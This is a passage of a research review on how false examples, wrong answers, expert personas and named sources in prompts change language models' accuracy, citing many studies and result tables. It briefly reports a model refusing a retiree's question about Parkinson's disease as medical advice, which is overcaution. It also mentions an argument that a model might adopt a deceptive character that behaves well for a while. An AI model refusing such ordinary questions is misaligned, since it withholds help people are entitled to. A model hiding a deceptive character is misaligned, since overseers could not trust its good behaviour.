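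GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with shifted ones. On datasets with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that matched the rule, instead of making scattered errors. That favours the task and copying accounts. But random labels, which follow no rule, also lowered accuracy by 15 points, about half as much as shifted labels did, so some of the drop with shifted labels may only reflect the loss of helpful examples.

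Halawi and colleagues used the *logit lens* to find where in the network the answer changes. This method applies the model's final decoding step to the activations at an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples in the early layers, then diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, wrong examples made the answers steadily worse. On all but one dataset, GPT-J would have been more accurate if it had stopped at layer 16. They call this *overthinking* and found it in all 11 models, including three instruction-tuned ones.

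The late attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, seem to be responsible for the drop in accuracy. When the researchers switched off every attention head after layer 16, GPT-J's accuracy with shifted labels rose from 37.4% to 47.6%, which recovers just over a third of the lost accuracy. Switching off the feed-forward layers instead raised it only to 38.0%. The effect varies between models. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers entirely raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

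### The heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues then looked for *false induction heads*, which attend to the wrong labels of similar examples and make the model more likely to output them. In a toy dataset where vegetables have the label "sport", such a head would respond to "beet" by attending to the word "sport" after "tomato" and "kale". They scored each head as follows:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to all other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

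With three labels, an attention head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of same-class examples and a total of 0.2 on the labels of other examples scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the labels scores zero if the three classes are equally common.

They removed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. This narrowed the gap between correct and shifted labels by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, with only a small loss when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads had little effect. They had chosen the five heads using only the toy dataset, so these heads evidently do something similar on real text. When only half of the labels in the prompt were wrong, removing the five heads narrowed the gap by 15%.

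To rule out that the model had simply learned new names for the classes, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one sentiment dataset. The early layers then did no better than chance, though with the real words they had beaten it even after wrong examples. So the early layers use what the words mean. The control doesn't show why the later layers override that meaning, which a model learning a reversed task would also have to do.

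*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports the task account. It studies prompts in which every worked sum is one too high. The expected answer to the next sum may not appear in the prompt, so copying an earlier answer isn't enough. The paper warns that removing false induction heads could damage useful abilities, because the heads involved also help with tasks such as decoding a cipher and adding in base 8. A model may not be able to distinguish a false example from an example of an unfamiliar but legitimate task.

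Copying and task-following seem to use different components. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier match, with "function vector" heads, which carry information about the task. The top 2% of each kind didn't overlap in seven of twelve models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The separation is only partial, though, because heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score highly on the other.

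Later studies disagree about whether small models can learn a reversed task from examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model improved at predicting swapped labels as it saw more examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't do this, partly because their answers never matched both the true label and the reversed label, but no answer could match both because the two labels always differ. The more informative result is that about 52% of answers on two sentiment datasets matched the reversed label, which looks more like confusion between two options than a newly learned rule.

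The number of examples also matters. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), four or five examples with wrong answers or wrong reasoning made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply as more were added, in one case by nearly half with 40. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) used only four or eight examples, and found that errors in them rarely hurt Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. The paper suggests that strong models may ignore the examples and solve the problem unaided. Examples with correct answers can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), Qiu, Peng and colleagues altered the inputs of examples while keeping every answer correct, and accuracy fell substantially in some cases, especially for smaller models.

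### Errors that spread to other subjects

The decisive test of the unreliable-author account is whether false statements about one subject lower accuracy on another. Ravfogel and colleagues found that false sentences lowered the probability of correct answers in Llama 3 8B, but all the sentences were about the same kind of fact.

A preregistered test on LessWrong, *research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, simple two-option questions on mixed subjects, such as whether apples are red or blue. Each came after up to ten other questions that the model appeared to have answered wrongly. With most instructions, one or two wrong answers changed little, but the error rate then rose roughly in a straight line to about 70% after ten. When the instructions told the model to be consistent with its earlier answers, the error rate exceeded 90% after four.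 The post cites an earlier study by Burns, Ye and colleagues that found most models robust to wrong answers placed before a question.

Copying can't explain this result, because each question had different options. Imitating an author who knows little can't explain it either, because such an author would guess and be right about half the time. To be wrong 70% of the time, the model has to identify the right answer and avoid it. Either it is imitating an author who is wrong on purpose, or it has inferred that its task is to pick the wrong word.

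The post also discusses the blogger Cleo Nardo's argument that a single bad answer could make a model permanently adopt a bad character. A deceptive character can behave well for a while, so good answers are little evidence against it, whereas a good character would never give the bad answer. This argument predicts a sudden collapse, which fits poorly with the gradual rise, except under the instructions that told the model to match its earlier behaviour.

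Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found something similar with arithmetic. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They also made a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong. The higher that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models generally handled long conversations better, but even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues describe this as drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

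Errors in ordinary prose spread much less. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), researchers changed the facts in the first sentence of model-written biographies and had the model continue. In one biography, they moved Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day. The share of correct facts in the second sentence fell by only 0.5%. The account would also predict a small effect, because one wrong date is weak evidence of an unreliable author.

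*From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports that correcting an early mistake in a model's answer reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the mistake with a different false statement reduced that share about as much. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model tracks whether the text so far is true, since later errors should then have remained about as common after the second false statement. However, nearly all of the original answers contained later errors, so generating any new continuation would probably have lowered the share somewhat.

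The most direct comparison between subjects comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), which tested Google's Gemma 3 27B after different conversations. These are its scores:

| Preceding text | General facts | Questions about chakras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 77.8% |
| Conversation about chakras | 95.0% | 0% |
| An "opposite day" prompt | 11.8% | – |

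After the conversation about chakras, energy centres that some spiritual traditions place in the body, the model got every question about chakras wrong but kept nearly all of its accuracy on general facts. It apparently adopted a view of one subject without becoming a generally unreliable author. The "opposite day" prompt, which changes the task for every question, reduced accuracy on general facts far more.

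These results suggest that errors in a prompt spread to other subjects mainly when they have the same format as the next question. A quiz full of wrong answers leads to more wrong answers, while a conversation built on one false belief mostly affects answers about that belief. The task account explains this pattern better than the idea that the model judges the author's general reliability.

### Repeating a wrong answer

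In everyday use, the false text in a prompt is often a wrong answer to the user's question. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro problems about shapes. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

They also tested seven smaller models on graduate-level science questions with four options, planting a randomly chosen wrong answer in the prompt. When the planted answer was repeated ten times, it made up between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers. If errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would have been 33%. The models' original accuracy on a question did little to predict whether they would adopt the planted answer.

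A model that repeats a wrong answer from its prompt appears to be copying, but it could also be predicting what an author who believed that answer would write, or deferring to the user. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) separates the effect of the answer from that of the reasoning before it. When models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were given a flawed solution that ended in the correct answer, they were right at least 95% of the time. When the reasoning was correct but the final answer was wrong, they were right only 35–40% of the time, and mostly repeated the wrong answer. If the models had been judging the author's reliability, the flaws in the reasoning would have influenced them more.

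Better evidence for copying comes from drafts marked as wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, incorrect solutions to problems and told them to check each one first. These are the results on 13 of the harder problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
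|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

GPT-5 barely changed on two of the four competitions in the study, so the effect on the strongest models is small and uneven.

Cheng and colleagues then told the model in the prompt that the draft was wrong and not to copy it. The open models still did much worse than with no draft. On a number puzzle where solutions can be compared step by step, their attempts also remained closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made without it. The prompt identified the error and asked for a correct solution, so neither an unreliable author nor a misunderstood task explains this. The warning did prevent a significant drop on MMLU, which tests knowledge more than reasoning, so warnings may work better when a model only has to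 recall a fact.

### False premises

A false statement can also be hidden inside a question. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small model, on the same facts in five framings. The model made 18 errors when the question assumed the falsehood, such as a request for the population of "London, capital of France". It made between one and four when the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth. An openly stated falsehood is at least as good a sign that the author is unreliable, so the model's inferences about the author can't explain the difference. The task the model is given seems to matter more.

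## Whether naming a trusted source or an expert in the prompt helps

Starting a prompt with "You are an expert in..." usually makes a model only slightly more accurate on factual questions, and some of these prompts make its answers worse. Many users assume that such prompts help, and the persona hypothesis predicts that they might. If false text in a prompt makes a model less accurate, signs of a reliable author might make it more accurate.

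### Professor Smith and the conspiracy theorist

An early test came with TruthfulQA itself. Lin and colleagues tried several prompts on the largest GPT-3. The default prompt was a short list of trivia questions with correct answers. The "helpful" prompt attributed similar answers to a Professor Smith, whose instructions were to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt gave three answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, one of which recommended crystals and energy healing. Two others imitated an online chat and a blog post. These are the percentages of answers that human judges rated true, informative, or both:

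| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (default) | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| None | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| Online chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| Helpful (Professor Smith) | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Harmful (conspiracy theorist) | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but mostly because GPT-3 declined to answer more often. True but uninformative answers rose from 2.2% to 36.7% of all answers, while answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 percentage points. The professor prompt did no better on true and informative answers than the anonymous blogger prompt or no prompt at all.

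However, GPT-3 mostly declined questions that it would otherwise have answered falsely. If it had declined at random, the share of true and informative answers would have fallen to about 12%. It must therefore have had some information about which of its answers were doubtful. The prompt got GPT-3 to use that information, but the instruction to say "I have no comment" may have been enough to do this even if the prompt hadn't mentioned a professor.

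The harmful prompt had a clearer effect on the claims in GPT-3's answers. None of the prompt's three examples is about organ donation, yet when asked why it is dangerous to be an organ donor, GPT-3 answered that the government will harvest your organs and kill you. It had evidently picked up the examples' voice and applied it to a new subject. Similarly, in Joshi and colleagues' finetuning experiment, false answers carried over to other questions much more clearly than true ones.

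### "According to Wikipedia"

Instead of describing a careful person, a prompt can name a source that the model has read. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured whether models then quoted Wikipedia more. Their measure, QUIP, is the share of an answer's 25-character sequences that appear word for word in a chosen corpus:

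QUIP = (25-character sequences in the answer that appear in the corpus) / (all 25-character sequences in the answer)

QUIP measures how much of an answer's wording appears in Wikipedia, not whether the answer is true. A 100-character answer contains 76 overlapping sequences of 25 characters. If it copies a Wikipedia sentence but changes one digit of a date in the middle, 25 of the 76 no longer match. The answer is false but still scores 67%, while a correct paraphrase could score far lower.

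Weller and colleagues did find fewer fabrications in answers with high scores. They checked 50 answers in each quarter of the scale and found fabrications in 20% of those in the lowest quarter and 6% of those in the highest. But they also found that models quote more when a question is about something that appears often in the training data. Models probably know more about those subjects, so the lower fabrication rate doesn't show that quoting more makes an answer more accurate.

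Their results for ChatGPT separate the two. The table shows some of the prompts they tried, with the QUIP score on Natural Questions (real search queries) and the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer on two sets of questions:

| Added to the question | QUIP, Natural Questions | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
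| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| Use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| A claim to be a confident, expert Wikipedia editor | 33.0 | 30.2 | 73.2 |
| A promise of a direct quote from Wikipedia | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |

The prompt that increased quoting most lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, and a different prompt increased accuracy most. Promising a direct quote made ChatGPT quote slightly more and answer correctly much less often. Naming Reddit reduced overlap with Wikipedia by 6.3 points but accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.0 points. We might expect a larger drop in accuracy if ChatGPT had been answering as a typical Reddit user would.

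One reason for the mismatch is that ChatGPT answered first and then explained its answer, and QUIP measured only the explanation. A prompt could therefore change the explanation without changing the answer. In one example, the researchers asked a smaller model to complete Smokey Bear's slogan, "Only you can prevent forest fires". With the Wikipedia prompt, it answered "Only you can remember" and then gave an explanation that overlapped more with Wikipedia than the one it gave without the prompt.

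The gains were larger in other tests. On Natural Questions, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, gave about a fifth more correct answers when told to use only Wikipedia. When the researchers named the US tax code in questions about tax cases, the overlap between ChatGPT's answers and the code rose from 4.4% to 13.3%, and its accuracy rose from 52% to 55%. Naming a suitable source can therefore help, but it changes a model's wording far more reliably than its accuracy.

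It is also unclear whether this effect comes from pretraining. Weller and colleagues compared two versions of Google's T5 model. The Wikipedia prompt roughly doubled overlap with Wikipedia in the version trained to follow instructions, but made almost no difference in the other. This suggests that the model learned to act on the request in post-training, although it learned the Wikipedia text in pretraining. The comparison may somewhat underestimate what the other version learned in pretraining, because Wikipedia articles don't begin with an instruction to use Wikipedia.

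### Expert roles and factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, ran one of the largest tests of assigning roles in prompts. They gave nine instruction-tuned models 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using prompts that named 162 different roles, ranging from lawyer and ecologist to mother and friend. No role significantly improved performance over a prompt without one, and some made it worse.

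Roles that matched the subject of the question, such as a lawyer for a question on law, beat roles that didn't by 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 2,410. Telling the model that it was talking to a lawyer also worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer. This is hard to explain if the benefit comes from the model writing as an expert would.

Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results produced a large gain, but this could happen even if the effects of roles were random. If each role independently had a 2% chance of correcting a given wrong answer, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 162 roles corrected it. The best role is useful only if it can be predicted in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried to predict it for four models, but their methods did little better than picking a role at random, and for one model they did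 worse.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models they tested, answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases. Personas therefore affect answers beyond the effect of rewording the prompt, but they don't necessarily improve them.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested expert prompts on nine models and 27 tasks. For TruthfulQA, the prompt was "You are an expert in fact-checking". Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the prompts helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B improved the most, doing better on 37% of tasks when the prompt named a fairly specific field. When the prompt named a very narrow field, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

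In one study, researchers gave models irrelevant details about themselves, such as a name or a favourite colour. The most harmful of the 18 details tested lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case, though the typical effect is smaller. If "Your favorite color is green" can change a model's accuracy, a change after "You are an expert" is weak evidence that the model has inferred a more reliable author.

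*Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report by Basil and colleagues at Wharton's Generative AI Labs, tested expert personas on hard multiple-choice questions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites it among several evaluations in which personas' effects on accuracy were small, different from question to question, or hard to predict.

### Where roles have helped and hurt in 2026

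Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short description and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, they asked Mistral 7B for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when given the persona of a mathematics expert.

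The same personas improved writing, formatting and the extraction of information from a text, as scored by another language model. Hu and colleagues suggest that personas help with what models learn in post-training, such as style, but interfere with recalling facts learned in pretraining. This explanation fits the MMLU result. It fits the results on open-ended questions less clearly, because expert personas raised scores in science and technology but lowered them in the humanities, and both require factual knowledge.

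The strongest positive result comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined expert roles with an instruction to reason step by step, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, and report gains of up to 44 points. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model and benchmark | Question only | Step by step | Step by step, with an expert role |
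|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 20.9 | 23.2 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o, algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 72.4 | 71.7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 88.6 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1, elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 79.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 85.4 | 32.8 | 51.4 |

The top row contains the 44-point gain, but the low score without a role is suspicious. The algebra questions have five options, so Gemma did no better than guessing, even though it solved about 86% of the school arithmetic problems. The bottom row would suggest that asking Gemma to think step by step made it much worse at elementary science, which also seems unlikely. Khan and colleagues' scoring program took the first apparent answer in a response, such as a capital letter from A to E. A response that discussed option A before choosing D could therefore be scored as A.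 If the expert role changed the layout of the response, it could raise the score without improving the reasoning.

The gains for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are harder to dismiss, but they depended on the role. When GPT-4.1 chose its own role for the algebra questions, its accuracy was 68.5%, about 12 points lower than with the question alone. Unconventional roles also lowered performance.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten personas on questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria. The personas raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by an average of 10.4 points. A professor persona helped most, adding 12.8 points, but the least helpful persona still added 8.1, so most of the gain did not depend on the persona being a professor. The larger Llama 3.3 70B became less accurate, and the choice of persona changed the accuracy of frontier models by at most 0.8 points.

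Naming an expert in the right field can also make answers worse. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), medical personas improved performance on urgent clinical cases but lowered accuracy by about 10 points in less urgent settings. Perhaps the models imitated emergency doctors by treating every case as an emergency, which wouldn't give them any more medical knowledge.

When a persona makes a model less accurate, the model usually still has the relevant knowledge. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) had models rate items while playing people who, according to the prompt, had never heard of those items. The models' own knowledge still influenced the ratings. Describing the user can also keep a model from using its knowledge. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), models responded that they didn't know the answer in 868 cases where they had answered the same question without a description of the user. In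 another example, a model refused to answer a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease because it treated the question as a request for medical advice.

### Why the gains are small

Post-training may already have selected a careful persona, as Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant suggests. An expert prompt would then improve accuracy only slightly, while a prompt that evokes a bad persona could still reduce it considerably. In the earlier example of the encyclopedia and the forum, if post-training has raised the probability of the encyclopedia to 95%, the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.95. A cue ten times more likely in the encyclopedia raises this to only 0.98, whereas a cue ten times more likely in the forum lowers it to 0.78.

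This would explain why it is easier to make models worse than better. It doesn't explain why expert personas sometimes lower accuracy, or why GPT-3, which had no such post-training and plenty of room to improve, gave hardly any more true and informative answers when prompted to answer as Professor Smith. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same prompts to a base model and its post-trained version, but Zheng, Hu, Khan, Luz de Araujo and their respective colleagues all used post-trained models.

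Naming a source or expert may change the tone of an answer without adding knowledge. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found small overall differences in quality but substantial changes in style. The roles did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the models judging the answers may prefer professional terminology, a possibility acknowledged in the paper.

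This explanation is probably enough for most MMLU questions. If a model never learned some fact about contract law, calling it a lawyer won't help. But this also makes MMLU a poor test of the persona hypothesis, which concerns cases where a model has learned both a true answer and a popular false one. A better test would use questions where the model gives the true answer in some contexts and a common misconception in others, and would count refusals separately. The TruthfulQA prompts come closest, but they were tested only on GPT-3, and they combine the professor persona with permission to decline to answer.

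The expert label may also be a poor match for the text where the model learned the fact. An encyclopedia article on Cleopatra doesn't begin with a statement that its author is an expert in ancient history, and people who do claim expertise online may be no more accurate than anyone else. In the original encyclopedia example, a cue that is only 10% more likely in the encyclopedia than in the forum raises the probability of the true answer only from 0.57 to 0.59.

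Weller and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Adding "Answer according to Wikipedia" to the prompt slightly improved ChatGPT's accuracy, while adding a claim to be an expert Wikipedia editor lowered it, though both name the same source. But when Zheng and colleagues measured how similar each role prompt was to the question, similarity predicted accuracy only weakly, and not for every model. A fairer test would use a cue that appeared beside the text in training, such as a web address if the model was trained with one in front of each document.

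## How models weigh claims attributed to named sources

Language models can rate the reliability of news outlets moderately well, but their ratings have little influence on which claims they accept. This matters for assistants that search the web, where a newspaper may give one figure and an anonymous forum post another. A claim attributed to a source gives the model new information, unlike a line such as "You are an expert", and the value of that information depends on the source.

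Nearly all the models in these experiments are post-trained, and none of the six main papers compares a base model with its post-trained version. Post-training could make a model more likely to accept suggestions, for instance if people rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. We therefore can't attribute the results to pretraining alone.

### Real news sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured how far a claim moves a model's answer when it comes with the name of a real news site. They used 4,248 questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. Each trial had three steps:

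1. They asked the model the question and recorded its answer.
2. They told the model that a named site had given a particular answer, and asked what it thought now. The site's answer was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.
3. They recorded the new answer. The *shift* is the absolute difference between the two answers.

For example, if a model first answers 40, is shown a site's answer of 60, and then answers 55, the shift is 15. A model that weighs sources well should shift further for reliable sites than for unreliable ones.

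The study's reliability score combines several well-known sets of ratings, which broadly agree with one another. Its sample of 132 news sites has 22 for each combination of high or low reliability and three levels of popularity, so that the effects of reliability and popularity can be separated.

Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the rank correlation between shift and reliability was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between shift and popularity was 0.07. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had the highest correlation with reliability, at 0.06. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that were closer to the truth than their own answers, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

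The correlation may understate how much models use the source. An answer about a country's population can shift by millions, while a percentage can't, and such differences would hide a modest effect of the source. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials in which two sites made the same claim about the same question. Models shifted further for the more reliable site in only 51–52% of pairs. This measure counts ties as half, which pulls it towards 50% whenever a model ignores both sites or fully adopts the claim from both. The real effect may therefore be somewhat larger than either measure shows, but it is clearly small.

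### Rating a source and using the rating

A model could fail this test because it misjudges how reliable the sites are, or because it judges them well but doesn't use that judgement. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues used another prompt that told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then change its answer a lot for a reliable site and little for an unreliable one.

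The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside ratings, so they contain some accurate information about real outlets. With this prompt, the shift correlated at only 0.089 with the outside ratings but at 0.46 with the models' own. The models' ratings are therefore only moderately accurate, and the models apply them imperfectly even under explicit instructions.

The prompt told the models to use their judgement, so the 0.46 doesn't show how much they use it in ordinary conversation. The models also rated each site after seeing its claim. An absurd claim might lead a model to keep its own answer and give the site a low rating, which would produce a correlation even if the model had learned nothing about the site. Asking for the rating first would avoid this.

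Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap when models read whole documents. They had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of real websites, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fanfiction.net, and labelled each document with a web address. They warned the models to disregard untrustworthy documents and set them three tasks. These are the failure rates, in per cent, when the untrustworthy document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was from Britannica:

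| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the fan fiction has the answer | 99.8 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Answer correctly when the two documents contradict each other | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Summarize the subject without using the fan fiction | 29.5 | 6.7 | 33.5 | 48.7 |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always followed Britannica when the documents disagreed, so it could evidently tell which was better. But almost half of its summaries contained material from the fan fiction. In the summary task, each document contributed a different fact, so o3 had to leave out a claim because of its source alone, without a conflicting claim to choose instead.

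Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model they tested could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The models may have relied partly on style, as well as the web address, to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. In a further test, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradictory detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's failure rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the machine-written documents. The researchers suggest the task was harder because both articles read like news.

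### Internal ratings of eight outlets

*Brand-as-Memory* found features that respond to the names of established outlets and tabloids, and also measured how Qwen2.5-VL-7B rates the credibility of eight outlets. The researchers showed the model screenshots of six articles on mundane subjects under different mastheads and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source.

Each outlet's score was the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". *The New York Times* scored 6.32, a 99.8% probability of "Yes", and the *National Enquirer* scored −4.59, a 1% probability. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings that the website Media Bias/Fact Check gives news outlets.

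With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Four of the eight are tabloids, so the model may be doing little more than separating tabloids from the other outlets. If the outside ratings put the four tabloids last and contained no ties, a model that also put them last but ordered the outlets at random within each group would still average a correlation of about 0.76. The model also made mistakes within the groups, such as rating the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, which Media Bias/Fact Check ranks higher.

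To find where the judgement forms, the researchers copied activations from a run with one masthead into a run with another. This had almost no effect in the early layers and began to change the answer at layer 19 of 28. They also found a direction in the activations at layer 20 that raised or lowered an outlet's score. It also worked, though less strongly, on seven outlets they hadn't used to find it, including InfoWars. The model therefore seems to have a general scale of credibility, not just separate ratings for the eight outlets.

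*Brand-as-Memory* also reports that the outlet's name influenced the score about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's evidence. The model still rated a reputable outlet as credible when its article relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The paper describes this as the name overriding the evidence. But the question was about the news source, so the model could reasonably answer mainly from the outlet's reputation. The experiment didn't test whether the model would treat the article's claims as true.

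The scale could also come from what people write about outlets. A model that has read many descriptions of the *Enquirer* as a gossip tabloid can learn that it has low credibility, as it would learn any other fact, and give it a low score without having tracked whether its stories were accurate.

### Invented sources and repetition

Invented sources have no reputation for a model to learn, so its responses to them show how it weighs whole types of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about an invented person, building or organization. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose one version. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals, all with made-up names.

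They measured how much the sources changed the model's choice:

preference = P(version A, with both sources named) − P(version A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 50% when neither version has a source. If that rises to 65% when version A is attributed to a government agency and version B to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over thousands of pairs and showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour the first or last option.

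Every model preferred claims with a source to claims without one. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Most models kept the same ranking when they were allowed to answer that the question couldn't be settled.

The number of copies of a table affected the models' preferences far more than the number of sources. When the social media user's table appeared twice, every model came to prefer it to the government's, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. This repetition shifted preferences by 30 points on average. Two copies from two different users shifted them by 34 points, but a single copy credited to both users shifted them by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's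 table.

Prompting the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without repetition, using only newspapers and private individuals as sources. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by almost 80% for government agencies and social media users too.

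The models were also asked directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's choices between tables and significantly stronger. In 38, it was significantly in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured information from younger people when choosing between tables, but rated older people as more credible when asked. A model's stated opinion of a source therefore does not reliably predict how it will treat that source's claims.

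Neither version of an invented person's birthday is true, so these preferences don't show that models have learned which sources are accurate. The models may have learned that government records are usually right about such details, or only that people usually treat those records as authoritative.

### Advice from a source that is always wrong

Another way to test whether models use a source's reliability is to state it in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with four options. Each prompt included a suggested answer attributed to a predictor, the predictor's accuracy, and a note that when the predictor is wrong, it picks at random from the three incorrect options.

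Bayes' rule determines how a model should respond if it accepts this description. A predictor with accuracy r names an option with probability r if that option is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if it isn't. The suggestion should therefore multiply the odds of the option by

3r / (1 − r)

At an accuracy of 25%, this equals 1, so the model should ignore the suggestion. At 0%, it should rule the option out. The last two columns show how often each model chose the suggested option:

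| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier for the odds | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0 | 73% | 79% |
| 25% | 1 | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | 3 | 72% | 87% |
| 95% | 57 | 75% | 94% |
| 100% | unlimited | 78% | 96% |

Both models chose the suggested option much more often even when the prompt stated that the predictor was never right. Qwen responded somewhat to the stated accuracy, while Gemma hardly did.

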